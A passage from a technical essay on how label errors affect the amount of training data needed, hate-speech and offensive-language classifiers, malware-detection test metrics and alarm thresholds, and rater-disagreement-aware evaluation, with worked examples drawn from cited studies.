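The full bound is *m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2τ)²), where *m* is the number of examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The table uses 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 2% chance of failure.

| Noise rate | Gap between the rules | Multiplier | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 1 | 9,200 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 | 14,400 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 | 25,600 |
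| 30% | 2 points | 6.3 | 57,600 |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 | 230,300 |
| 45% | 0.5 points | 100 | 921,000 |

As the noise rate rises, the multiplier on the amount of data needed grows slowly at first and then very fast. Cutting the noise rate from 10% to zero reduces the data needed by about a third, while cutting it from 40% to 30% reduces it by three-quarters.

These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a program may need fewer. If every label is known to be right, the program can discard a rule the first time it disagrees with a label, and about 220 examples are enough in the case above. The multiplier is therefore more useful for comparing two noisy datasets than for comparing a noisy dataset with a perfect one.

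Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, describe a different route that leads to much the same rate. They build on a finding by the computer scientist Michael Kearns that nearly every learning algorithm studied in this theory can work from summary statistics alone, such as the share of files that are both obfuscated and malicious. Suppose that share is 12%, and another 3% of files are obfuscated and harmless. With 20% random errors, the recorded labels put the two shares at 10.2% and 4.8%. An engineer who knows the noise rate can recover the true figure:

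(0.8 × 10.2% − 0.2 × 4.8%) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 12%

Dividing by 0.6 also makes any sampling error about 1.7 times as large, so offsetting it takes about (1/0.6)² ≈ 2.8 times as much data.

### Reading the rate from rater agreement

Teams rarely know their noise rate, but they can often measure agreement between raters. Suppose two raters each make random, independent errors at rate τ, and the two classes are equally common. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − τ)² + τ², and chance agreement is 0.5. Cohen's kappa then simplifies to

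κ = (1 − 2τ)²

So the data requirement is multiplied by 1/κ. A kappa of 0.8 implies a noise rate of about 5% and 1.25 times as much data, and a kappa of 0.4 implies about 18% and 2.5 times as much. This estimate fails if the raters make the same mistakes. For example, two antivirus products that run the same engine have a kappa near 1 whatever their error rate.

The exchange rate also helps a team decide whether to collect three votes on each post or one vote on three times as many posts. If each rater has a 20% error rate, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. With 30,000 votes, the team could produce 30,000 single-vote labels, worth about 10,800 clean ones, or 10,000 majority labels, worth about 6,300. Single votes are the better choice if the errors are random and unlabelled posts cost nothing. They are a poor choice for a rare class such as the Locky ransomware family, because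 there are few new examples to collect. With single votes, the team also can't see which posts are contested.

### Errors that more data cannot repair

Angluin and Laird's method works because random errors affect every rule alike, so the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements in the long run. Systematic errors can give a wrong rule the fewest disagreements. In the earlier example, antivirus engines label a new malware family's files "benign" 90% of the time. On those files, a rule that flags the family disagrees with 90% of the labels, while a rule that lets it through disagrees with 10%. With an 80-point gap, a few dozen files are enough to make the program choose the wrong rule, and a million would only make that choice more certain.

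The formula doesn't show this problem. At a noise rate of 90%, the multiplier is only 1.6, because squaring 1 − 2τ removes the minus sign.

Deliberate errors are the extreme case. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li about an adversary who controls a fixed share of the training examples and can choose both the examples and their labels. For a very wide range of rule sets, no algorithm can reliably reach the engineer's target error rate if the adversary's share is as large as that target. To get down to 1% error, the engineer has to keep the adversary's share below 1%, however large the dataset. If the errors are random, an algorithm with enough examples can still reach the target when almost half the labels are wrong. Unintentional systematic errors fall somewhere between these cases, because they aren't chosen to do harm but can still be concentrated on one kind of input.

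Most datasets contain both random and systematic errors, and only the random ones average out as the dataset grows. If 5% of all posts are hateful posts in coded slang that raters always label "normal", the classifier's overall error rate cannot fall below 5%.

### Neural networks trained on mostly wrong labels

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended the result for random errors to neural networks in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They assumed that an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong classes, and proved that certain networks approach the best possible decisions as the data grows without limit, provided the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. This threshold rises from 50% for two classes to 90% for ten because the wrong labels are split among more classes.

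In an earlier experiment, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that highest level, the right digit had about 11% of the labels and each wrong digit about 10%. A network with four convolutional layers, a design suited to images, still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images, while a much simpler network fell to about 40%. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, a large network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

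Rolnick and colleagues also found that, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, or about 23 times as many.

The exchange rate predicts almost the same ratio, (51/11)², or about 21. With *k* random labels per clean one, the right class leads each wrong class by 1/(1 + *k*) of the labels, and this lead replaces 1 − 2τ. The match suggests that the old theory is a reasonable guide even for networks it was not developed for, though two points are weak evidence for a law.

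The experiment's main limit is that the errors depended at most on an image's class and never on the image itself. In one test, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to that with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. It mattered little whether the most common wrong digit was easy to confuse with the right one. Khan and Misri's text classifier lost much more accuracy from confusable errors than from random ones, but their confusable errors all went to a single option, so this concentration may have mattered more than the resemblance.

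When Rolnick and colleagues took the mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 itself, accuracy fell only about half as much. Images of pure static with random labels did no harm. Wrong labels are therefore much less of a concern on junk than on inputs like those the model has to classify.

Later results on language models are less encouraging when there are only two classes. In the 2026 experiment on Yelp reviews, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the three fine-tuned models by between 9 and 37 points. At that noise rate the multiplier is 25, so a training set that would be ample with clean labels can easily be too small.

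### Two HateXplain experiments that removed contested posts

Removing contested posts is an easy way to make a dataset look better. Five researchers reported large gains from doing this on HateXplain in two preprints from November 2025. *The Reliability Fallacy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) merged "hateful" and "offensive" into one "toxic" class and compared the full set of 20,148 posts, labelled by majority vote, with the 13,761 posts on which all three raters agreed. *More Than a Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison and added one with the original three classes, where all three raters agreed on 9,845 of 19,229 posts.

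Both preprints tested five kinds of model. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. A GRU is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, and ALBERT is a compact version of the language model BERT.

| Model | Two classes, all posts | Two classes, unanimous posts | Three classes, all posts | Three classes, unanimous posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
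| Logistic regression | 0.6637 | 0.7138 | 0.6518 | 0.7646 |
| Random forest | 0.6887 | 0.7356 | 0.6552 | 0.7730 |
| LightGBM | 0.6810 | 0.7323 | 0.6526 | 0.7673 |
| GRU | 0.7196 | 0.7877 | 0.5984 | 0.7367 |
| ALBERT | 0.7447 | 0.8126 | 0.6894 | 0.8165 |

Every model scored higher on posts whose annotators all agreed on the label. ALBERT gained 6.8 points with two classes and 12.7 with three. Both preprints conclude that ambiguous labels limit performance more than the choice of model does, and Wang and colleagues add that a team can get better results from less data if the labels are good.

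The experiments don't support this conclusion, because the researchers changed the test as well as the training data. They split each version of the dataset separately into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so removing the contested posts also removed them from the test set. A classifier trained on unanimous posts was therefore tested on easier posts, and its higher score could come from better training, the easier test, or both.

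Because the unanimous sets were smaller, Xu and colleagues ran a control for size. They trained ALBERT on a random sample of 9,845 posts from the full three-class set and again got an F1 of about 0.69. Dataset size therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the control model was still tested on a mixture of clear and contested posts. The control is better evidence about label quantity. Halving the number of ordinary majority-vote labels barely changed ALBERT's F1, so buying twice as many would probably have gained little.

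An easier test can raise scores substantially. The BERT model that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels scored 11 points higher on unanimous posts than on all posts. A difference of that size would account for most of ALBERT's 12.7-point gain in the three-class comparison, but this is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models, measures and splits of the data.

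The preprints' results also support this. Choosing among three classes is normally harder than choosing between two, yet logistic regression scored 0.7138 on unanimous posts with two classes and 0.7646 with three. Random forest, LightGBM and ALBERT also scored higher with three. Xu and colleagues see ALBERT's steady score as a sign that it handles complex tasks well when the labels are clean. But the three-class version also leaves out 3,916 posts that all the raters considered toxic but did not all put in the same class. Removing those posts seems to have more than offset the difficulty added by the extra class.

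Wang and colleagues also report that ALBERT wrongly flagged 44.0% of normal posts in the full test and 31.1% in the unanimous one. They attribute the higher rate to ambiguous training labels that blurred the decision boundary. The difference could also arise because the unanimous test is easier. About a third of the posts with a majority label of "normal" had one rater who disagreed. If the model trained on all posts wrongly flagged 31.1% of the unanimous normal posts and 69% of the disputed ones, its overall rate would be 44.0%. A rate of 69% is high, but one rater had found something offensive in each of those disputed posts.

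A further problem with the claim about model choice is that the result depends on the number of classes. With two classes, moving from logistic regression to ALBERT raised F1 by 8.1 points on the full set, more than the 6.8 points ALBERT gained from unanimous posts. With three classes, the gain from unanimous posts was larger. Wang and colleagues also argue that clean labels matter more than training on the words raters highlighted, which HateXplain had recommended, but they did not train a model on those words.

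A classifier trained only on clear cases may also learn a narrower task. When Wang and colleagues trained LightGBM on posts that annotators had labelled unanimously, it relied mostly on explicit slurs. When trained on all posts, it also gave weight to words such as "stupid", whose force depends on context. They describe this as dilution, but a platform has to judge posts containing such words too.

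### Testing different training sets on the same tweets

A fair comparison requires training classifiers on different data and testing them all on the same posts. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) did this in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They collected English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five American raters labelled each tweet "offensive" or "not offensive". To limit careless work, the team hid a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five, and removed raters who got fewer than 70% of these right.

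The team sorted the tweets by whether the raters had voted 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and drew 900 training tweets from each group, half offensive and half not. They then fine-tuned BERT on different combinations of these groups and tested every version on the same held-out tweets. The last column shows the results when BERT had first trained on a general collection of abusive tweets. For the last three rows, the team gave the 3–2 tweets random labels.

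| Training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 after general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 |
| All three groups | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 |
| 3–2, random labels | 900 | 0.505 | 0.576 |
| 5–0, and 3–2 with random labels | 1,800 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
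| All three, with random labels for 3–2 | 2,700 | 0.719 | 0.730 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700, while training on the 900 most contested ones worked much worse. Adding the tweets with a 3–2 split to the unanimous ones lowered F1 by 2.3 points. This is much stronger evidence that contested posts make poor training examples than the HateXplain preprints offer, although differences of a point or less could easily be chance.

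Leonardelli and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on two topics and tested on the third. Training on 600 unanimous tweets gave an F1 of 0.719, and training on 1,800 mixed ones gave 0.722.

The contested labels still carried information. The 3–2 tweets gave an F1 of 0.639 with their real labels and 0.505 with random ones, about what guessing would achieve. This control is also the paper's cleanest test of label quality, because only the labels change. The other rows compare different tweets, and unanimous tweets may be better examples partly because their wording is clearer.

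The exchange rate helps explain why a 3–2 label is worth so little. If 60% of all potential raters would call a tweet offensive, a 3–2 split matches that majority view only 60% of the time, just as a 2–1 split does. As a record of the majority view, the label therefore has a noise rate of 40% and a multiplier of 25. Some of the 3–2 tweets would probably divide the population much less evenly and happened to get an unrepresentative sample of raters, so 3–2 labels as a group are worth more than that.

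The unanimous tweets also took more votes to collect, even though there were fewer of them. Only about 8% of the tweets in the study were unanimously offensive, so finding 450 of them means labelling about 5,600 tweets, which takes 28,000 votes. A set of 2,700 tweets, half of them offensive by majority vote, needs only about 4,400 labelled tweets and 22,000 votes. Classifiers trained on the two sets were equally good, so discarding the less certain tweets saved no money on labelling.

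The relevance of the tweets also mattered. BERT trained only on the general collection of about 100,000 tweets reached 0.667. With 900 tweets on the right topics whose labels were unanimous, it reached 0.746. The older labels may have been good, but they came from different conversations and followed different instructions.

### How much the test tweets matter

Leonardelli and colleagues also divided the test tweets by how far annotators agreed. The classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.847 on unanimous test tweets, 0.763 on those with a 4–1 split and 0.552 on those with a 3–2 split. It scored 0.746 on the full test set. Keeping only the unanimous test tweets would have raised its score by 10 points without any change to the classifier, close to the gain in Muhumuza and colleagues' figures. Replacing the 900 unanimous training tweets with the full 2,700 changed the score on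 the fixed test set by only 0.1 points.

Training a classifier on contested tweets did not prepare it well for classifying them. The classifier trained on 3–2 tweets scored 0.567 on that group, while the one trained on 5–0 and 4–1 tweets scored 0.574. The classifier trained on 3–2 tweets still did slightly better than the one trained only on unanimous tweets, so the team's statement that higher-agreement training data works better in all cases is a little too strong.

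The team found that other people's systems also did better on tweets whose raters agreed. They had five new raters label 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language. The 81 systems, out of 85 entered, that had an F1 above 0.75 averaged 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on 4–1 tweets and 0.656 on 3–2 tweets. About three-quarters of the sample was unanimous, which helps explain why most entries scored above 0.90 overall.

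Contested posts are probably rarer in ordinary traffic than in the training experiments. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that raters would split 3–2 on about 12% of the 400,000 tweets they first collected, but they deliberately chose ambiguous tweets for labelling. HateXplain collected its posts by searching for words typical of hate speech. A platform that samples its posts at random would have fewer contested posts to remove, and so less to gain from removing them.

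BERT dates from 2018, and current language models are trained on far more text before fine-tuning. They may need fewer examples to learn what "offensive" means, which would lower the value of extra labels of either kind. They could also infer the raters' rule better from contested cases. The figures above are therefore more useful for designing such experiments than for deciding how many labels a team needs today.

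### Replacing 100,000 crowd labels at Google

Google Research described a much larger reduction in 2025, for language models that detect unsafe advertisements. According to joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blogger's summary of the work, the method has four steps:

1. A language model labels a large pool of advertisements, with few or no examples to guide it.
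2. A program groups similar advertisements and finds places where groups labelled "safe" and "unsafe" overlap. These are the cases that the model finds confusing.
3. Human experts label a selection of those cases.
4. Engineers fine-tune the model on the expert labels, measure its agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, and repeat the process until kappa stops improving.

The researchers compared the new method with fine-tuning on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. After five or six rounds, the new method had used about 250 to 450 expert labels. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 55% to 65% higher than when the model was trained on crowd labels. A rise in kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, for instance, would be a 60% gain. The new method used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels, so the 10,000-fold figure in the headline must refer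 to a different setting.

Random errors in the crowd labels can't explain this result. For 100,000 labels to be only as useful as 450 clean ones, (1 − 2τ)² would have to be 0.0045, which means a noise rate of about 47%. Crowd workers who read the instructions should have a lower error rate than that.

Other differences between the two conditions are more likely explanations. The crowd may have made systematic errors, such as misunderstanding the same part of the advertising policy, which extra labels would not correct. The experts also labeled selected borderline advertisements, while most of a large ordinary sample is probably obviously harmless and adds little. And since experts supplied the standard for the final score, a model trained on expert labels had an advantage. The result is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from label quality.

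The method also depends on the experts agreeing with one another. The technology site KOCPC reports that the expert labels reliably beat the crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above 0.8. This condition helps reconcile Google's result, which came from deliberately seeking out borderline cases, with Leonardelli and colleagues' finding that borderline tweets were the worst training examples. A model can learn the boundary from borderline cases only if the people labeling them agree on where it is. Experts applying a detailed advertising policy may agree, while five members of the public judging whether a political tweet is offensive often do not.

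A kappa above 0.8 usually describes agreement over a whole sample, so experts could agree on almost every obvious advertisement and still disagree on many of the borderline ones that the method sends them. A team that copies the method should measure agreement on those cases separately.

### When each kind of label is worth buying

A team can test whether it needs more labels by training its classifier on half of its data and then on all of it, and scoring both versions on the same trusted examples. If the version trained on all the data scores higher, more labels should help. If the scores are about the same, more labels of the same kind probably won't, as in the control on HateXplain. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag saw little change at Twitter when they trained on 80% of their data.

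To learn whether the labels are the problem, the team can have experts relabel a random sample. A sample of 400 examples can estimate a 20% noise rate to within about 4 percentage points. The pattern of the errors matters more than the rate, so the experts should also check small groups of similar items, which a random sample can miss.

If the errors look random and new examples are plentiful, cheap labels are often the better purchase. Suppose a team has $10,000. Crowd labels cost $0.10 each and are wrong 20% of the time, while expert labels cost $2 each and are wrong 2% of the time. The team can buy 100,000 crowd labels, which are about as useful as 36,000 clean ones, or 5,000 expert labels, which are about as useful as 4,600 clean ones. Expert labels would be better only if the crowd's error rate were above 39%.

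This calculation changes if the errors are systematic. Suppose 3% of posts use some coded slang and all of them are hateful, but the crowd labels them all "normal". The team could spend $1,000 of its budget on 500 expert labels for posts in that slang. The remaining $9,000 would still buy 90,000 crowd labels, so the classifier would lose little accuracy on ordinary posts.

Adding the expert labels would not be enough, however. The 90,000 crowd labels include about 2,700 wrong ones on posts in the slang, which would outnumber the 500 correct ones by more than five to one. A classifier trained on both would give such posts a score of only about 16%. The team also has to remove or replace the crowd's labels for these posts. It can keep the rest, which fits a conjecture by Priebe and colleagues that methods that use noisy data will beat those that ignore it.

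Security teams have another reason to prefer better labels over more labels. If a classifier fits all its training labels exactly, a larger dataset with the same noise rate can make it easier to evade, even while its ordinary accuracy improves. For test sets, the choice is between more items and more raters per item, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a way to balance the two.

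For contested posts, a platform needs to decide its policy before it pays for more labels or better ones. If raters disagree because the rules don't specify whether an insult to a politician counts as offensive, neither more votes nor more experts will settle the question. Once the platform has clarified the rule, a small number of careful labels can be enough to train a classifier to apply it. A platform that wants to preserve the disagreement should instead pay for more votes per post.

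Small sets of careful labels are most valuable when policies change or when malware authors and fraudulent advertisers change their methods. A team can have 450 advertisements relabelled within days of a new rule, which would be much harder with 100,000. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs even less preparation. It looks up relevant examples and gives them to a language model along with the advertisement to be judged, and Google can use it to enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days. Each example has far more influence there than in a training set of 100,000. If the lookup returns only a handful and one has the wrong label, there are few correct ones to outweigh it.

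## How label errors distort tests and alarm thresholds

Even a perfect detector can score badly on a test set with a few wrong labels, especially when malicious items are rare. Suppose a test set has 1,000,000 files, of which 10,000 are malicious, and a detector flags exactly those 10,000. If the labellers wrongly marked 0.5% of the harmless files "malicious", that class has 4,950 extra files, or 14,950 in all. The detector flags only 10,000 of them, so its measured recall is 67%.

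Suppose the labellers made the opposite mistake and marked 10% of the malicious files "benign". The detector still flags those 1,000 files, and they count as false alarms. Since 991,000 files now have a "benign" label, the measured false-positive rate is 1,000 / 991,000, or 0.10%. Only 0.5% of all labels are wrong in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

The table shows the perfect detector's results on test sets of the same size with different shares of malicious files.

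| Malicious share | Recall, if 0.5% of harmless files have a "malicious" label | False-positive rate, if 10% of malicious files have a "benign" label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 66.9% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.01% |

As malware becomes rarer in a test set, false "malicious" labels come to outnumber correct ones, and measured recall falls sharply. Malware mislabeled "benign" distorts the false-positive rate most when the test set contains a lot of malware. Half of the test files in EMBER2024 are malicious, so if 1% of that malware were labeled "benign", a perfect detector would have a measured false-positive rate of about 1%. Joyce and colleagues reported their classifier's recall at that same false-positive rate.

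### Meeting a target of 0.1%

Security teams often decide how many false alarms they can handle and set the threshold to match. On the test set with 10,000 malicious files, a target false alarm rate of 0.1% allows about 990 false alarms. If 10% of the malware is labeled "benign", the perfect detector's 1,000 correct alerts on those files count as false alarms, and its measured rate of 0.101% slightly exceeds the target. A team that trusted the test would have to raise the threshold until the detector missed some malware.

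The loss is larger for a detector that makes mistakes. The table shows a hypothetical example that flags mislabelled malware as often as other malware.

| Threshold | Malware flagged | Harmless files flagged | True false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 990 | 0.100% | 0.196% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 500 | 0.051% | 0.141% |
| High | 8,000 | 190 | 0.019% | 0.100% |

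The low threshold meets the false-alarm target, but the test shows almost twice the permitted rate. The team therefore chooses the high threshold to avoid false alarms it could have handled, and misses another 1,500 malicious files.

Systematic label errors can make the measured recall wrong while leaving the measured false-positive rate about right. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 malicious files, and 1,000 of them, all from a new family that the detector also misses, are labelled "benign". The detector doesn't flag those 1,000 files, so none of them counts as a false alarm. But if it flags 95% of the other 9,000, the measured recall is 95%, while the true recall is 85.5%.

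### Correcting the threshold when the error rates are known

Capping one kind of error while making the other as rare as possible is known as Neyman–Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapted it to wrong labels. Let *m*₀ be the share of files labelled "benign" that really are harmless, and *m*₁ the share of files labelled "malicious" that are harmless. Let *F*₀ and *F*₁ be the shares of these two groups that the detector flags, so that *F*₀ is the measured false-positive rate. If the errors are random within each class, then

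true false-positive rate = *F*₀ − (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × (1 − *m*₀) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)

The formula works because each labelled group mixes harmless and malicious files in known proportions. Each group gives one equation, and the two equations share two unknowns, the true false-positive rate and the true recall.

For the imaginary detector, *m*₀ is 990,000 / 991,000, or about 99.9%, and *m*₁ is 0. At the low threshold, *F*₀ is 0.196% and *F*₁ is 95%. Subtracting the correction of 0.096 percentage points leaves the true rate of 0.100%, so the team can keep the low threshold.

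A measured false-alarm rate also varies by chance, so a team may want to be 95% sure that the true rate is below its target. One method sets the threshold at one of the highest scores among held-out harmless files. For a target of 0.1%, it needs at least 2,995 files, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score. But 2,995 files labelled "benign" would contain about three malicious ones on average. If the detector ranks malware above harmless files, the threshold will be the score of a malicious file. With three such files, the detector would miss three-quarters of all malware on average.

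Yao and colleagues' method corrects for label errors when choosing the threshold. They tested it on 4,601 emails after flipping the training labels of 3.2% of the legitimate messages and 7.8% of the spam. They wanted to flag at most 10% of legitimate mail and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Across 1,000 runs with a random forest, the method that ignored label errors never exceeded the limit but missed 15.2% of the spam on average. The corrected method exceeded the limit in 8.0% of runs and missed 12.0% of the spam on average. With logistic regression, the correction reduced the missed spam from 27.2% to 20.5%.

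### When the error rates are unknown

Teams rarely know the error rates of their labels, and correcting for the wrong rate can be worse than not correcting at all. Yao and colleagues simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each recorded class were wrong, then tested their method with different assumed error rates. The limits were the same as in the spam test.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Runs over the limit, 200 examples per class | Runs over the limit, 2,000 per class | Bad items missed, 2,000 per class |
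|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| None | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |

If the estimated label error rates are too high, the method subtracts too much and sets the threshold too low. More data makes this worse, because the allowance for chance shrinks but the error in the correction doesn't. Estimates that are too low keep the risk within the limit, but the method then misses more bad items. Even unbiased estimates failed to keep the risk within the limit, presumably because they are too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues therefore want experts to supply deliberately low estimates.

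Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the error rates from the noisy data itself. Like learning a noise table, this requires a further assumption: that the logarithm of the odds that an item is bad is a weighted sum of its features. For the most innocent-looking items, the true probability then approaches zero. If 2% of those items still have a "malicious" label, the method treats the 2% as labelling errors. With two classes, it works as follows:

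1. Guess the error rates and the feature weights.
2. For each item, use the features and the recorded label to calculate the probability that it is truly bad.
3. Update the error rates and weights to fit those probabilities, and repeat step 2 until the fit stops improving.
4. Estimate the false-positive rate at each threshold by adding up the flagged items' probabilities of being harmless and dividing by the estimated number of harmless items. Choose the threshold at which this reaches the target.

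In a simulation with a target false-positive rate of 5% and 5,000 examples per recorded class, ignoring the label errors produced an average false-positive rate of 1.7% and left 45.9% of bad items undetected. Yao and colleagues' method, given the true error rates, had a false-positive rate of 3.9% and missed 31.9% of bad items. The new method had a rate of 5.0% and missed 27.8%. In another simulation, where the data did not fit the new method's assumption, its false-positive rate was 6.0%, above the target.

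Part of this gap arises because the two methods have different goals. Yao and colleagues' method is designed to stay under the limit in nearly every run, so its average is lower. The new method is designed to hit the target itself and will exceed it in many runs. Zhang and colleagues also report that the older method can do no better than ignoring the errors when it has only bounds on the error rates. But the formula they print for those bounds always works out to "no wrong labels", which would explain the result. The 3% bound did help in Yao and colleagues' own simulation.

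Both methods assume that errors are random within each class, and Zhang and colleagues leave errors that depend on the item to future work. The assumption matters a great deal for missed malware. Suppose the imaginary detector flags 1,900 harmless files and none of the 1,000 mislabelled ones. The measured false-positive rate is 0.192%, which is correct. The formula would still subtract 0.096 percentage points, which would put the corrected rate just under the 0.1% target, and the team would get almost twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

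Analysts can avoid this problem by examining flagged files that have a "benign" label. At the low threshold in the earlier table, 1,940 files fit that description, and 950 of them are malware. Analysts could check a random 200 and estimate the true false-positive rate to within about 0.014 percentage points, whether the label errors are random or systematic. Recall is much harder to check this way, because the 500 malicious files the detector missed are spread among almost 990,000 unflagged ones.

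### Audits of test sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten standard test sets and found an average label error rate of at least 3.3%. Removing or correcting the errors didn't change the models' rankings on those benchmarks. This is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because random errors at that rate would shrink a one-point difference between two-class models to about 0.93 points without changing their order. But an unchanged ranking doesn't mean that a measured false-positive rate of 0.1% is accurate.

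Classifier rankings may be less stable on security data, where label errors are often systematic. For example, one detector's scores changed drastically after Flood and colleagues corrected an intrusion dataset.

Auditors of toxicity data also have to decide which disagreements are errors. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes a dataset in which raters answered several questions about each comment and then reviewed their disagreements. Before the review, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted answers that could both be right as matches, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the raters usually accepted the other reading as valid.

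An auditor who dropped the comments that were still contested would make the test easier, as happened in the two HateXplain preprints.

### Scoring a classifier against each rater

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compare a classifier's decision with every rater's opinion instead of a single majority label. They first try to remove careless answers. A rater's "primary label" is the one that he or she would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. The method has four steps:

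1. **Estimate how often raters slip.** Many datasets include questions that raters answered more than once as an attention check. With two classes and a slip rate of *p*, two answers from the same rater differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Raters who contradict themselves 18% of the time therefore have a slip rate of 10%. If a dataset has no repeated questions, the method approximates the rate from patterns in the table of raters' answers.
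2. **Remove the slips.** In a simple two-class version, if a share *v* of the votes is "toxic", the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is (*v* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). With a slip rate of 10%, a 90–10 vote becomes unanimous, while a 60–40 vote becomes 62.5–37.5.
3. **Compare the decision with each primary label.** On the second comment, a classifier that answers "toxic" is right for 62.5% of raters and wrong for the others.
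4. **Calculate the usual measure**, such as precision or recall, from all these comparisons.

Gordon and colleagues' main result concerns a popular toxicity task from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The task uses ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Jigsaw said that models reached 0.95. Gordon and colleagues calculated that, after their adjustment, even a classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly would reach only 0.73. The adjustment made little difference for classic tasks such as recognising objects in images.

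A made-up example shows how the score can fall so far. Suppose that, in a set of 100 comments, 60% of raters find each of 10 comments toxic, 30% find each of another 30 toxic, and nobody objects to the remaining 60. The average rater finds 15 comments toxic. A classifier that always gives the majority answer flags only the first 10, which include 6 of those 15. Its ROC AUC against individual opinions is 0.68. It would be 0.89 if the classifier instead scored each comment by the share of raters who object.

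Much of the loss in this example comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer. Gordon and colleagues defend scoring a single decision because a platform has to remove a comment or leave it up. Their 0.73 is therefore a ceiling for a classifier that predicts the combined label, not the score of a particular model. They suggest calculating this ceiling on a small sample before paying for a full dataset, so a team can rewrite the task if the ceiling is too low.

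High overall agreement can hide disagreement about harmful posts when those posts are rare. Gordon and colleagues cite a set of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all raters did so for only 1.3%, so raters disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that a classifier should flag.

Repeating the question does not catch every kind of false disagreement. In *ToxiREX*, raters sometimes gave different answers that were both correct. A rater who gives the same one each time has a stable primary label, so repetition would not show that the two raters actually agree.

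### One label per item or several

A team comparing two classifiers can spend its labelling budget on several labels per item or on more items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that with two classes and a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. They assumed that each label is more likely right than wrong. They also conjectured that the result holds for small budgets, and found no exception in almost five billion settings they checked numerically.

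Only items on which the two classifiers disagree affect the comparison. Random errors shrink the measured difference in accuracy, just as they shrink the gap between Angluin and Laird's rules. With single labels that are right 80% of the time, the measured difference averages 0.6 times the true one. With majority votes of three such labels, it averages 0.79 times the true one, or 1.32 times the single-label figure. But the same budget then covers a third as many items, so chance variation grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Three votes never increase the measured difference by more than a factor of 1.5, which is too little to make up for the lost items. This comparison uses only a rough bound on the chance of error, so the full proof is longer.

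For example, suppose two classifiers are 80% and 81% accurate and make their mistakes independently, and a test can use 1,500 labels that are each right 80% of the time. Labeling 1,500 examples once identifies the better classifier about 65% of the time, compared with 61% for labeling 500 examples three times and taking the majority, so neither method is reliable but the first does better.

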